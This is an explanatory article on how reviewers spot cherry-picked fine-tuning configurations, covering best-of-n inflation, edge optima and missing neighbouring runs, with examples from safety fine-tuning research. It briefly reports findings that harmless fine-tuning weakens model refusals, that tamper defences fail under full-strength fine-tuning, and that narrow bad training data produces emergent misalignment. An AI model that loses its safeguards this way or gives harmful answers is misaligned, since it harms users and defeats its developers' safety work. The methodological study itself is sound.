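# How reviewers and replicators detect a cherry-picked fine-tuning configuration

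## What a cherry-picked configuration is and what counts as a warning sign

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of general text. Companies use it to fit a model to a particular job. Safety researchers use it to change how a model responds to dangerous requests, or to test whether such a change survives further training, and both uses are called safety fine-tuning. Researchers choose the settings for each training run in advance, such as how large a step the model takes after each batch of examples, and the outcome can vary a good deal with these choices. Yet a paper tends to rest its main claim on a single choice of settings. Readers who see only that result cannot tell whether it is typical of the method or the most favorable of many attempts.

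### A small experiment and its vocabulary

A hypothetical experiment shows where researchers have choices to make. A team has a chat model that refuses most harmful requests. It also has a defence, a new training method meant to keep the model refusing even after a customer fine-tunes it on harmless data. The team applies the defence, fine-tunes the model on 10,000 cooking questions, gives it 400 harmful requests and records the percentage it refuses. It then repeats the fine-tuning and the test on an undefended copy. This copy is the baseline, which is the untreated model or other method that a paper compares with its own method.

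The team has to set the hyperparameters before each run. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's weights, the batch size is the number of examples used in each step, and the number of epochs is the number of passes through the data. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) describe in *Learning Rate Matters* as the prevailing way to fine-tune large models efficiently, adds another hyperparameter, the adapter rank r. Where a layer of the original model multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, LoRA keeps W fixed and computes Wx + (α/r)BAx, where α is a scaling factor. Training changes only the two thin matrices A and B, whose smaller dimension is r. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank of 16 means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

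A configuration is one complete choice of hyperparameters. Suppose the team keeps the rank at 16 and tries three learning rates (0.00001, 0.00002 and 0.00005), two batch sizes (16 and 64) and two training lengths (one epoch and three). These values form a grid of 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 configurations, and a set of runs that covers the grid is called a sweep. Two configurations are neighbours if they differ by one grid step in a single hyperparameter, so the configuration with the middle learning rate, batch size 16 and one epoch has four neighbours. Each run also has a seed, a number that fixes its random choices, such as the order of the training data. Running the same configuration with another seed produces a slightly different model.

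The team may also have looked at the standard recipe, the settings that library defaults, provider defaults or earlier papers have made usual for this kind of training. It may keep a sweep log, which records the settings, time, seed and result of every run, including failed ones. The headline configuration is the one that produced the result supporting the paper's main claim. A re-sweep is a new sweep that outsiders later run around that configuration.

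A headline configuration is cherry-picked when the researchers chose it because it favours the claim and did not report the selection or the less favourable runs. A team that picks the best of its 12 configurations and reports all 12 results has not cherry-picked. Researchers can also cherry-pick without intending to mislead. They drop disappointing runs because they suspect a bug or the paper is short of space, and then forget that they did so. In *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) analyse how the choice of hyperparameter grid can decide which of two algorithms appears to win. They treat the well-intentioned researcher with limited resources as the common case and deliberate gaming as the rare one.

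### Why the best of twelve looks better than it is

Selection would inflate the team's result even if the settings made no difference at all. Suppose that all 12 configurations are equally good, that each would refuse 80% of the harmful requests on average over many runs, and that single runs scatter around this average with a standard deviation of 3 points. The team runs each configuration once. The mean of its 12 results will lie close to 80%, but the highest of them will not. If the scatter follows the normal distribution, the highest of n independent results lies on average this many standard deviations above the mean:

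E = n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

Here φ(x) is the density of a standard normal variable at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that the variable falls below x. The integrand describes one result landing at x while the other n − 1 fall below it, and the factor n accounts for the fact that any of the results could be the highest. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general formula, which also covers the second highest result, the third and so on. For n = 12 the integral is about 1.63, and 1.63 × 3 is 4.9. The team should therefore expect its best configuration to score about 85%, but a fresh run of that configuration to score 80%.

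Most of the inflation comes from the first few runs. The expected excess is 1.7 points for the better of two runs, 3.5 for the best of five and 5.8 for the best of 24. Averaging each of the 12 configurations over five seeds before choosing would cut the expected excess from 4.9 points to 2.2, because the standard deviation of a five-run mean is 3/√5, or about 1.3. If the configurations do differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real, and 4.9 points is an upper limit on luck's contribution.

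The same pattern appears in real data. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a study of 2,047 benchmark datasets, measured how much reporting the best of several seeds inflates AUC, a score that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking. The best of 10 seeds was 0.016 too high on average and the best of 100 was 0.026 too high, a ratio of about 1.6, as the formula predicts. The inflation nearly disappeared once a dataset reached 5,000 examples. This is less reassuring for safety work, because safety tests often consist of a few hundred prompts. Two seeds can also produce models that really do behave differently, and adding prompts won't average away that difference.

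### What resembles cherry-picking without being it

The usual protection against this inflation is to choose a configuration on one set of data and report its score on another. The team could split its 400 harmful requests in half, pick the configuration that does best on the first 200 (the validation data), and publish its score on the other 200 (the test data). Luck specific to the first half won't raise the score on the second. This is honest tuning, and a paper that describes it has a headline configuration that is tuned but not cherry-picked. However, if the winning model did well because of a lucky seed, it will also do well on the test half, and the published score will be right for that model but too high for the method. Correcting this requires new runs with new seeds.

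A team that selected nothing can also get an unusually good result because of its seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models on harmless instructions, repeating each run with five seeds and identical settings. They counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with one billion parameters after four epochs, the share ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. Some of that gap came from randomness in how the model generates its answers. A range of nine points across five runs suggests a standard deviation of about 4, so the 3 points in the invented experiment are plausible, if perhaps a little high for a typical case. A team that trained one model once and got 0.73 would have reported it in good faith, but the result would look just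 like a selected one.

Overtuning is harder to distinguish from cherry-picking because it does involve choosing by noise. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) considers every configuration that was the best so far on the validation data at some point in the search. It defines overtuning as the test error of the current best minus the lowest test error among those configurations. For example, three configurations might take the lead in turn, with validation errors of 20%, 17% and 16% and test errors of 21%, 18% and 19.5%. The search then ends on a configuration whose test error is 1.5 points higher than the second one's. Dividing by the 3 points of test improvement between the first and second configurations gives a relative overtuning of 0.5, meaning that half of the gain was lost. The paper uses a separate term, meta-overfitting, for the 3.5-point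 gap between the last configuration's validation and test errors. This gap measures how optimistic the validation score was, and it can be large even when the search picked the right configuration.

When Schneider and colleagues reanalysed the published records of seven large tuning studies, they found no overtuning in about 60% of runs and severe overtuning, where the search lost all its gains or more, in about 10%. These shares exclude the many runs in which tuning had barely improved the test score. The studies differed widely, and three (LCBench, PD1 and FCNet) showed very little overtuning. A Leiden bachelor's thesis by Agbaria (2026), *Meta-overfitting and Overtuning of Small Language Models Binary Classification Task Fine-tuning*, covers 480 searches of 30 trials each on four very small language models. Average overtuning was about 0.04 percentage points on the larger dataset and 0.28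 on the smaller one. Even the smaller dataset had 1,257 validation examples, several times as many as the invented team has, so a safety sweep could overtune more. A team that overtunes and then reports its test score mostly hurts itself, because it publishes an honest 19.5% when it could have had 18%.

A real effect can also exist only in a narrow range of settings. In the experiments of *AsFT* (2025), two earlier defences, SafeInstr and BEA, kept harmful answers rare within a small band of learning rates, and harmful answers rose rapidly outside it. *AsFT* proposes a competing defence, so the comparison calls for some care, but the pattern is plausible. A researcher can accurately report such a defence at a learning rate where it works by also saying how narrow the band is. Knowing the band and leaving it out is cherry-picking, even though every rerun at the headline configuration will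 succeed.

### Four kinds of claim

How much damage selection does depends on what the paper claims. It does the least damage to a claim that an effect can occur, because one genuine instance is enough to establish it. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), for example, claimed that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. One of its experiments trained Llama-2-7b-Chat for one epoch on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions, under two learning rates and four batch sizes, and the paper reported the results for all eight configurations. GPT-4, used as the judge, rated 0.3% of the answers highly harmful before training and between 15.8% and 46.4% afterwards, depending on the configuration. The claim would still have been true if the paper had reported only one of the eight, whichever it was. This protection depends on the effect being large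 relative to the noise. A 5-point effect that appears in one configuration out of 12 is what the best-of-12 calculation predicts when there is no effect.

Claims about the typical size of an effect have no such protection. In that same grid, a reader who saw only the highest figure would think the damage three times as great as a reader who saw only the lowest. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama-2 chat model on another harmless instruction set. By adjusting only hyperparameters such as the learning rate and batch size, they reduced the rate of unsafe answers from 15.96% to 4.62% while keeping the model about as useful. They conclude that earlier work overstated the danger because of poor training choices. That may well be right, but 4.62% also came from a search, this time for a low number. Neither figure estimates what a customer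 who picks ordinary settings should expect, which requires the distribution of results across the settings customers actually use.

Claims that one method beats another are less reliable when the two receive unequal tuning. If the invented team takes the best of 12 runs for its defence but only a single run for the baseline, the defence will appear to win by 4.9 points on average even when the two are equally good. If both get 12 runs, the expected difference is zero. Unequal or absent tuning seems to be the norm in the LoRA literature. Lee and colleagues surveyed 64 papers on improved versions of LoRA and found that fewer than 30% had tuned the learning rate. They then tuned plain LoRA and nine of the improved versions in the same way, on mathematics, common-sense reasoning, code and instruction following. The best results of all ten methods were within 1–2% of each other, though some of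 the original papers had reported gains of 10% or more. The methods differed mainly in the learning rate at which they performed best. One of them, PiSSA, needed a learning rate about ten times lower than plain LoRA did, so a comparison at any single learning rate would have favoured some methods over others.

These tests measured ability rather than safety, and some safety comparisons do give the same ranking across learning rates. The benchmark paper *SPQR* (2025) measured how well several safety methods survive harmless further training at learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.0001. All the methods did worse at higher rates, but their order stayed the same.

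The most vulnerable claim is that a safeguard holds under all settings. Successful configurations can't prove it, however many there are, because a single failure would refute it. A paper that shows one successful configuration therefore gives the claim almost no support. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, found that defences which gave some protection against a weakened form of further training largely failed against the full-strength version. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, advise researchers to restrict such claims to well-defined conditions that they have examined rigorously, which makes the claims narrower but allows reviewers to check them.

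Whether a setting is suspicious therefore depends on what the paper claims. A high learning rate and a small batch, which caused the most damage in the eight-configuration grid above, make harm easier to demonstrate, so a defence that survives them has passed a harder test. Gentle training makes a defence look strong and a demonstration of harm look weak. In a comparison, any setting that handicaps the baseline makes the paper's result look better. A reviewer has to write down the claim before looking at the hyperparameter table, then ask whether each setting would push the result towards that claim or away from it.

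### What makes an observation a warning sign

A warning sign is an observation that is more likely if the authors cherry-picked the headline configuration than if they did not. Its strength is the ratio of those two probabilities. The second probability must account for every innocent explanation, including the lucky seeds, overtuned searches and narrow effects described above, as well as common practice in the field. An observation that is equally common in papers with and without cherry-picking is not a warning sign, even if it looks suspicious.

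Bayes' rule turns the ratio into a probability. The figures here are invented, since nobody knows the true ones. Suppose that 20% of papers in some field have a cherry-picked headline configuration, and that a certain sign appears in 60% of those and in 20% of the honest ones. Of 100 papers, 12 of the 20 cherry-picked ones and 16 of the 80 honest ones show the sign. So 12 of the 28 papers with the sign, or 43%, are cherry-picked. The sign more than doubles the probability of cherry-picking, but the paper is still more likely to be honest. A reviewer therefore has good reason to ask the authors for their sweep log, but not to accuse them of anything. Among the 72 papers without the sign, 8 are cherry-picked, so its absence lowers the probability to 11%.

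Odds are easier to work with when there is more than one sign. The prior odds are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The sign multiplies them by 60/20 = 3, which gives 3 to 4, the same 43%. A second sign of equal strength, if it is independent of the first, multiplies them by 3 again, which gives 9 to 4. That is a probability of 69%, so nearly one in three papers that show both signs is still honest.

A warning sign can be much weaker evidence than it seems if honest papers often show it too. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, 46 of the 64 papers presented results under a fixed learning rate. If that share, 72%, is the rate among honest papers, seeing this feature would raise the probability of cherry-picking only from 20% to 26%, even if every cherry-picked paper had it. An untuned learning rate may still leave the paper's claim badly supported, but it is weak evidence that anyone selected the result.

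Multiplying the odds to go from 43% to 69% is valid only if the two signs are independent within each group. Among honest papers, those with the first sign must be no more likely than the others to have the second, and the same must hold among cherry-picked papers. Signs that share a cause break this condition. A laboratory with a small compute budget will run one seed, skip the neighbouring configurations and take its baseline's settings from an earlier paper. A reviewer who counted these as three separate signs and multiplied by 3 each time would get odds of 27 to 4, or 87%, even though the team may only have lacked hardware.

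Among papers that already show the first sign, the correct multiplier for the second is its probability in cherry-picked papers divided by its probability in honest ones. Suppose 90% of the cherry-picked papers with the first sign also show the second, and tight budgets cause 75% of the honest ones to do so. The multiplier is then 1.2 instead of 3, and the probability of cherry-picking rises from 43% to 47%. Reviewers will seldom have such figures, but they can ask whether one ordinary circumstance would produce both signs. If it would, they can count the two signs as little more than one.

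## Headline settings at the edge of the searched range or at unusual values

A paper that reports a hyperparameter search usually gives the range searched, so readers can see where the headline setting falls within it. An edge optimum is a best result at the lowest or highest value tried. Readers can't tell from it how the next value out would perform, and the authors may have ended the range there because they had already seen the results beyond it.

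### Two ways the curve can continue

Suppose a paper proposes a training method that makes a chat model refuse more harmful requests. The authors try three learning rates. Refusals rise by 2 percentage points at 0.00001, by 5 at 0.00003 and by 11 at 0.0001, and the paper's main claim is based on the 11-point rise. The paper gives no result for 0.0003.

At a learning rate of 0.0003, the effect might grow to 16 points while the model answers general-knowledge questions as well as before. In that case the authors stopped searching too early, perhaps because they ran out of money, and their headline figure of 11 points at 0.0001 understates how large the effect can get. Or the effect might shrink to 1 point while the general-knowledge score drops from 62% to 31%, because the training has damaged the model so badly that it no longer writes coherent refusals. If the authors saw this and left it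 out, they ended the reported range where the result looked best. The 11-point effect at 0.0001 would still be real, but readers would wrongly think that stronger training keeps increasing it.

The three published numbers are equally consistent with both explanations. To tell them apart, a reader can ask for the effect and the general-knowledge score at 0.0003, and for the general-knowledge scores at the three published rates. If the scores at the published rates are 62%, 61% and 52%, the damage had already begun at the headline setting. A reader can also ask when the authors fixed the upper limit, because they can't have chosen it for its result if they wrote it down before the first run.

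The effect alone may not show whether the model still works. Some safety papers count harmful answers instead of refusals, and a model that produces gibberish gives no harmful answers. On that measure, the effect could seem to grow at 0.0003 while the model stopped producing coherent text.

The learning-rate sweeps of Lee and colleagues show that accuracy can either rise or collapse beyond the point where a search might stop. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, a small open model, on mathematics with plain LoRA and a batch size of 64. Accuracy was 17.5% at a learning rate of 0.0002 and peaked at 20.5% at 0.00063. It was still 19.8% at 0.0011, then fell to 13.3% at 0.002 and 1.5% at 0.0036. A search that ended at 0.0002 would have missed 3 points of accuracy, while one that ended at 0.00063 would have included the peak but not the collapse. The drop from 0.00063 to 0.0011 is within the noise between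 runs, so it is safer for a reader to ask for two or three values past the edge than for one, which may not reveal a collapse.

In a comparison, a best setting at the edge of the searched range matters at least as much for the baseline as for the new method. PiSSA, one of the LoRA variants in the same experiment, peaked at 0.0002 with 20.7%. It would have beaten plain LoRA by 3.1 points on a grid that ended there, but it won by only 0.2 on the full grid. Both methods do best at the edge of the shorter grid, and the results on that grid don't show that only plain LoRA would improve beyond it.

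### The boundary check

The usual advice on optima at the edge of the searched range comes from guides for people who train models. The best-known statement of it is in *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a page of Google's tuning playbook, which five researchers and engineers wrote from their own experience and present as opinion. They call a search space "suspicious" if its best point is close to the boundary, because a better point may lie outside. To check for this, they plot the result of every run against one hyperparameter at a time. If the best runs cluster near an edge, they advise expanding the range and searching again until the best runs no longer cluster there. They are suspicious of the range and draw no conclusion about anyone's motives.

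The same page describes a case in which a wider range would not help. Sometimes every run above a certain learning rate diverges, meaning that training breaks down, and the best runs sit just below that limit. The model may then have a stability problem that keeps it from using higher rates. If the authors leave the failed runs out of their table, they appear not to have tried higher rates. Reporting the failures clears this up.

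Thinking Machines, a company that offers fine-tuning as a service, gives similar advice in its *Sweep case study*. It suggests trying learning rates from about a tenth of the default to ten times the default, and adding more if the plot of loss against learning rate does not show a full U shape. Loss measures how badly the model predicts its training text. This approach works well for loss, which normally gets worse when the learning rate is too low or too high, but a safety effect may not have a peak.

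Some researchers publish the rule they use to extend the range. In *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026), the rule was to extend the grid by a factor of √10, about 3.2, whenever the best value lay at an edge, at most twice. *Ambient Discrete Diffusion* (2026) reports a similar procedure together with the full sweep. For one model fine-tuned on chemistry papers, the lowest of the three learning rates first tried, 0.00003, gave the best perplexity, a measure of prediction error, at 10.50. The researchers then ran one more test at 0.00001 and got 10.51, which showed that they had not missed a better value beyond the edge.

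A setting can also lie at the edge of the searched range without being an optimum. *Using Transformers to Generate 3-Manifold Triangulations* (2026) tried six learning rates from 0.0006 to 0.006 and used the lowest for all its models to keep training stable. The paper notes that a separate rate for each model depth would have given better losses. Because the choice made the results slightly worse, it gives no reason to suspect cherry-picking.

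In safety research, the best setting can also fall at the edge of the searched range for an innocent reason, because some effects grow with the amount of training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied models that had learned from narrow bad examples, such as risky financial advice, and then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. In most cases this emergent misalignment became stronger as the loss on the training data fell. A team that tries three training lengths will therefore often find the strongest effect at the longest one, and the effect size it reports will depend on where it stopped. Comparisons between datasets also depend on training settings, and Zhang and colleagues note that many claims about which data cause the most misalignment overlook simple ones such as the learning rate.

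### How often chance puts the best value at an edge

Edge optima are common even when the settings make no difference. If a team tries m values of one hyperparameter and all are equally good, each is equally likely to come out best by luck. Two of them are edges, so the probability of an edge optimum is 2/m, or 40% for five values. With d hyperparameters and m values of each, the winner avoids every edge with probability (1 − 2/m)^d. The probability that at least one of its settings lies at an edge is therefore

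P = 1 − (1 − 2/m)^d

For five values and three hyperparameters, this is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%.

| Values of each hyperparameter | One hyperparameter | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 89% | 96% |
| 5 | 40% | 64% | 78% |
| 10 | 20% | 36% | 49% |

If a search tries only two values of a hyperparameter, the best value is always at the edge of the range. The cooking-question experiment's grid of 12 configurations had two batch sizes and two training lengths, so any winner would have been at an edge. The same is true of the published grid used to show how harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals, because its eight configurations included only two learning rates.

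An edge optimum alone is therefore weak evidence of cherry-picking. Suppose the starting probability is again an invented 20%, and 78% of honest papers have at least one setting at an edge. Even if every cherry-picked paper had one too, finding one would multiply the odds of cherry-picking by only 1/0.78, or 1.28, and raise the probability to 24%.

The 2/m formula assumes that each value on an honest paper's grid is equally likely to be the best. Edge optima will be rarer than that if the effect has a real peak and the grid is centred on it, and more common if the effect keeps growing with training. A reader can make an edge optimum more informative by deciding in advance which hyperparameter matters most and which of its two edges would favour the claim. With five values, the best one would fall at that edge by chance only 20% of the time. If every cherry-picked paper showed this exact pattern,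 seeing it would multiply the odds of cherry-picking by 5, raising a prior probability of 20% to 56%. The increase would be smaller if only some of them did.

A trend towards the edge of the searched range is weaker evidence than it seems when each value has only one run, because three results that differ by luck alone come out in rising order one time in six. If the authors repeated their runs and the effect still roughly doubles with each step, as in 2, 5, 11, the trend is probably real. The result at the next value past the edge then becomes more important to know, but the trend doesn't show that anyone hid that result.

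### Values that no regular grid would contain

A headline setting can also stand out because of its digits. Researchers who search over a grid tend to use round numbers or numbers a constant factor apart. A learning rate of 0.000037 or a training run of 471 steps fits neither pattern. Neither does a result from a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) at step 340. Such a value may mean that somebody adjusted the setting by hand until the result looked right.

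Some odd-looking values are ordinary grid points. A geometric grid of n values from a to b consists of the numbers a(b/a)^(k/(n−1)), with k running from 0 to n − 1, so anyone who knows the end points and the number of values can quickly check whether a reported value is on the grid. The best learning rate for the baseline in *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) was 0.0008963, which is the k = 1 value in the paper's grid of four values from 0.0003 to 0.008. Lee and colleagues used rates such as 0.00011247, 0.0002, 0.00035566 and 0.00063246. Each is 1.778 times the one before, which puts four values in every factor of ten.

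Other search methods often produce odd values. Random search draws each value from a range, so almost none are round. Bayesian search fits a statistical model to the results so far to choose the next value. Google recommends a variant of random search for exploration and Bayesian search for the final tuning, so a team that follows this advice will end up with strange decimals. A grid can also produce them if the researchers refine it. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* multiplied the current learning rate by factors including √2 and 1/√2 in the second stage of its search.

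Many of the other unusual values come from simple arithmetic. A team that trains on 10,000 examples in batches of 64 needs 157 steps for one pass through the data and 471 for three. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), a paper on preventing emergent misalignment, used a constant learning rate of 0.0000375 in its longer runs. In its shorter runs, the rate had started at 0.000075 and decreased steadily to zero, averaging 0.0000375. The researchers chose the constant rate so that the first pass through the data would change the model by about the same amount in both cases.

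A provider's default can look even stranger. Thinking Machines recommends a default learning rate of 0.0002856415043086949 for the Llama-3.1-8B model. According to its guide *SL hyperparams*, this is a base rate of 0.00005, multiplied by 10 for LoRA and adjusted for the model's hidden size, the width of its internal layers. For this model, the calculation is 0.00005 × 10 × (2000/4096)^0.781. The company's reference page for this calculation lists formulas only for Llama and Qwen models, so the default would not explain an odd learning rate in a paper that used any other model family.

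Researchers also carry unusual values from one paper to the next when they reuse code. An inherited value may suit the new experiment badly, but the new authors did not pick it to improve their result.

Adjusting settings by hand can be ordinary practice. Google's *Learning rate* explains why many papers have complicated schedules that lower the learning rate at irregular steps. The researchers train until the validation score stops improving, then pause, lower the rate and resume, repeating this until the deadline. They therefore select the step counts based on validation results, but not necessarily to make a claim look stronger.

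Reviewers can distinguish all these sources from hand-picking by asking which procedure produced the value and what other values it produced. A random search leaves a list of equally odd numbers, each with its result. Inherited code has an earlier version containing the same number, and anyone can call a provider's function and compare the output. If someone picked the value by hand, there may be no list, or only a few informal attempts close to the final value. An author who answers "it worked best" may be honest, but should still report the results of the attempts that worked less well.

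A single run can also offer many checkpoints to choose from. Saving the model every 20 steps leaves 23 checkpoints in a run of 471 steps. Google warns that scores can jump from step to step late in training, so a run can end on a lucky or an unlucky step. A team that picks the checkpoint with the best refusal rate on its test prompts will tend to pick a lucky one. Reviewers can ask what rule the team used to select the checkpoint and what the refusal rate was at all the others.

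A value whose digits have an innocent explanation can still come with an inflated result. If a random search tried 50 equally good configurations, with the 3-point scatter assumed for the cooking-question experiment, the top score would be about 6.7 points too high.

### When the range decides the winner

The choice of range can reverse the outcome of a comparison as well as exaggerate an effect. Cooper and colleagues showed this with optimizers, the rules that turn each batch's errors into changes to the model's weights. They first repeated a well-known 2017 experiment that trained VGG16, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. The original study compared Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, with simpler optimizers that do not, including stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Heavy Ball. It tuned the learning rate and left Adam's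 other settings at their defaults. Cooper and colleagues ran each setting five times and, like the original study, found Adam less accurate than the simpler methods.

Cooper and colleagues then tuned ε as well, which most researchers leave at its usual value of 10⁻⁸. Adam changes each weight by αm/(√v + ε), where α is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's gradients and v is a running average of their squares. At its usual value, ε mainly prevents division by zero. When ε is much larger than √v, the change is approximately (α/ε)m, which is essentially what Heavy Ball does. Adam can therefore imitate Heavy Ball if ε is tuned, so it should perform at least as well. They started with 25 values of ε from 10⁻¹² to 10¹², moved the range towards the best results, and ended up with 10¹⁰ to 10¹². With ε tuned, all three optimizers reached about 92% accuracy, so Adam was no longer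 behind. The error bars in the first experiment didn't reveal the problem because they measured the scatter between runs, not the effect of the range.

Their second example used ordinary settings to train an LSTM, an older type of language network. They compared two optimizers, Heavy Ball and Nesterov, and repeated each search ten times. Nesterov did better when the learning-rate grid was 1 and every multiple of 5 up to 40, but Heavy Ball did better when the grid was 10, 20, 30 and 40. Every value in the second grid is also in the first, and removing values can't improve any method's best result. Apart from noise, then, the reversal must have happened because the second grid left out the value that worked best with Nesterov. Both grids stopped at 40, so a reviewer who checked only the upper edge, and not for values skipped below it, would have missed the problem.

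To describe the general problem, Cooper and colleagues imagine a demon, borrowed from Descartes, who wants to mislead a reader about which of two methods is better. The demon may run any search it likes, with any range and any seed. It may also erase logs before it shows the reader what is left. The one thing it can't control is the random-number generator itself. Let p be a conclusion such as "SGD beats Adam". The reader is safe from a demon with computing time t if

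¬(◇ₜBp ∧ ◇ₜB¬p)

Here B means "the reader concludes", and ◇ₜ means "the demon can bring it about within an expected time t". The formula therefore rules out cases where the demon could lead the reader to either p or its opposite. The two optimizer searches above fail this test.

The proposed defence is a stricter way of drawing conclusions from random search. The researcher runs K × R trials, splits them into R groups of K, and accepts a conclusion only if every group supports it. Cooper and colleagues prove that this is safe against the demon if

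R ≥ √(t e^(γK) / K)

The number of groups grows only with the square root of the demon's computing time, which favours the honest researcher. However, the guarantee assumes that the permitted searches are similar, meaning that none is more than e^γ times as likely as another to draw a trial from any given region of settings. Suppose K is 10 and the demon can run 10,000 trials. If γ is 0.1, so the probabilities differ by at most about 11%, the researcher needs 53 groups, or 530 trials. If γ is 1, which allows a factor of 2.7, the researcher needs about 47,000 trials, more than the demon can run.

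The assumption also excludes the example that motivated the theorem. A search that fixes ε at its default shares no settings with one that draws ε from 10¹⁰ to 10¹², so no finite γ covers both. The defence therefore protects readers only when everyone already roughly agrees on the range.

Cooper and colleagues tried a looser version on the image experiment, with 200 random trials for each optimizer. They drew 11 results at a time, took the majority conclusion, and repeated this 10,000 times. About 79% of these votes went against the claim that SGD beats Adam, and 83% went against the claim that Heavy Ball beats Adam. A reader who requires 75% agreement would reject both claims. A reader who requires 80% would reject only the claim about Heavy Ball, and one who requires 90% would draw no conclusion.

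Even here, the search ranges probably influenced the outcome. Adam's trials came from a narrow band that the first stage of the search had already found to be good, and their accuracies were all around 91% or 92%. Heavy Ball's trials covered a much wider range of learning rates, and many ended at 10%, the accuracy of guessing among ten classes. Part of Adam's majority over Heavy Ball may therefore come from the choice of range rather than the optimizer.

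For everyday research, Cooper and colleagues advise researchers to explain how they chose the range and to make it wide enough to include values at which performance starts to get worse. Under this advice, the team that stopped at a learning rate of 0.0001 would also have had to run 0.0003, and to keep raising the rate if the effect was still growing.

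## Neighbouring configurations missing from the report

Results can be missing from inside the searched range as well as beyond its edge. Suppose a paper mentions four learning rates and three training lengths, which imply a grid of 12 configurations, but reports results for only five. If the other seven include the neighbours of the headline configuration, readers can't tell whether the headline result is typical of the settings around it or an isolated high point.

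Missing neighbours are not a sign of cherry-picking when a paper uses one fixed configuration throughout. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) compares a new defence with several earlier ones and fine-tunes every model for 20 epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001. It reports no neighbouring configurations, but readers have no reason to think that any were run.

### Four forms of the gap

A paper can report a sweep by naming only the best configuration. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a training set of 2,400 examples, half of them harmful requests and half harmless requests that look harmful. They swept 108 combinations of learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. A learning rate of 0.000001 with a batch size of 1 and two epochs did best on a score that combines safety with willingness to answer harmless questions.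 They also say that the model performed consistently well, but a reader can't check this without the scores of the other 107 combinations, or at least of those with neighbouring settings.

Li and colleagues reported all 15 results from another search, in which they combined three amounts of harmful requests with five amounts of harmless ones to decide how many examples of each to include. With the chosen mixture of 1,200 each, the model gave unsafe answers to 1.1% of harmful prompts and refused 1.4% of harmless ones. In the four neighbouring mixtures, unsafe rates were 1.1% to 1.6% and refusal rates 1.2% to 2.8%, so the chosen mixture was not an isolated success.

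Sometimes a table omits the result for a configuration that the text lists. For an experiment with ten training examples, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* lists training lengths of 1, 3, 5 and 10 epochs, but the table starts at 3. The omission is probably unimportant. One epoch was a single training step for the Llama model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave highly harmful answers to 7.3% of requests after three epochs, compared with 87.3% after ten. A low figure for one epoch would not have weakened the claim that such training can cause harm.

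Missing neighbours can be harder to notice when a paper includes ablations, which change one part of a method to see how much it matters, but the ablations use different settings from the headline result. Suppose the headline result comes from three epochs at a learning rate of 0.00005, while the authors compared adapter ranks after one epoch at 0.00001. Their ablation may show that rank makes little difference after one epoch at the lower rate, but it includes no neighbour of the headline configuration, and rank could matter much more at the headline settings.

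Settings can also change from one figure to the next. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, trained a Llama-2 chat model on school mathematics for six epochs at a learning rate of 0.0001, on medical conversations for three epochs at 0.00002, and on general instructions for one epoch at 0.00002. They say they chose the mathematics setting for its accuracy on mathematics, and took the medical setting and the learning rate for general instructions from earlier work. None of these reasons depends on the safety results. When a paper changes settings between figures without giving a reason, each figure may show whichever configuration looked best for that figure.

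### Rebuilding the grid

To find missing configurations, a reviewer lists every configuration mentioned in the main text, appendix, captions and any configuration files released with the code, along with its result if the paper gives one. Configuration files are especially useful because they may list every value the authors planned to try. The reviewer then arranges the configurations in a table and marks the empty cells next to the headline configuration.

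Suppose a paper's main table shows that a defence raises the refusal rate by 12 percentage points after three epochs at a learning rate of 0.00005. A caption mentions a gain of 9 points after three epochs at 0.00002. An appendix gives the gains after one epoch as 4, 6 and 9 points at learning rates of 0.00001, 0.00002 and 0.0001. The released configuration file lists all four of these learning rates, along with training lengths of one, three and five epochs.

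| Learning rate | One epoch | Three epochs | Five epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 4 | – | – |
| 0.00002 | 6 | 9 | – |
| 0.00005 | missing neighbour | 12 (headline) | missing neighbour |
| 0.0001 | 9 | missing neighbour | – |

Three of the headline configuration's four neighbours are missing, and the appendix skips the headline learning rate. The configuration file does not prove that the authors ran all 12 configurations. They may have planned to vary one hyperparameter at a time, which would take only six runs. But doing this from the headline configuration would have produced results for all four neighbours.

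A grid can have many empty cells even when none of them is next to the headline configuration. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* reported eight combinations of learning rate and batch size at one epoch, plus runs of three and five epochs at the headline learning rate and batch size. The full grid would have 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 cells, so 14 are empty. But the headline configuration is in a corner of the grid and has only three neighbours, all of which the paper reports.

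### What the empty cells could hide

A reviewer can calculate how much the missing results might change the average. If a paper reports k of N configurations with a mean gain of g, and each of the others has a gain of at least L, the mean over the whole grid is at least

(kg + (N − k)L) / N

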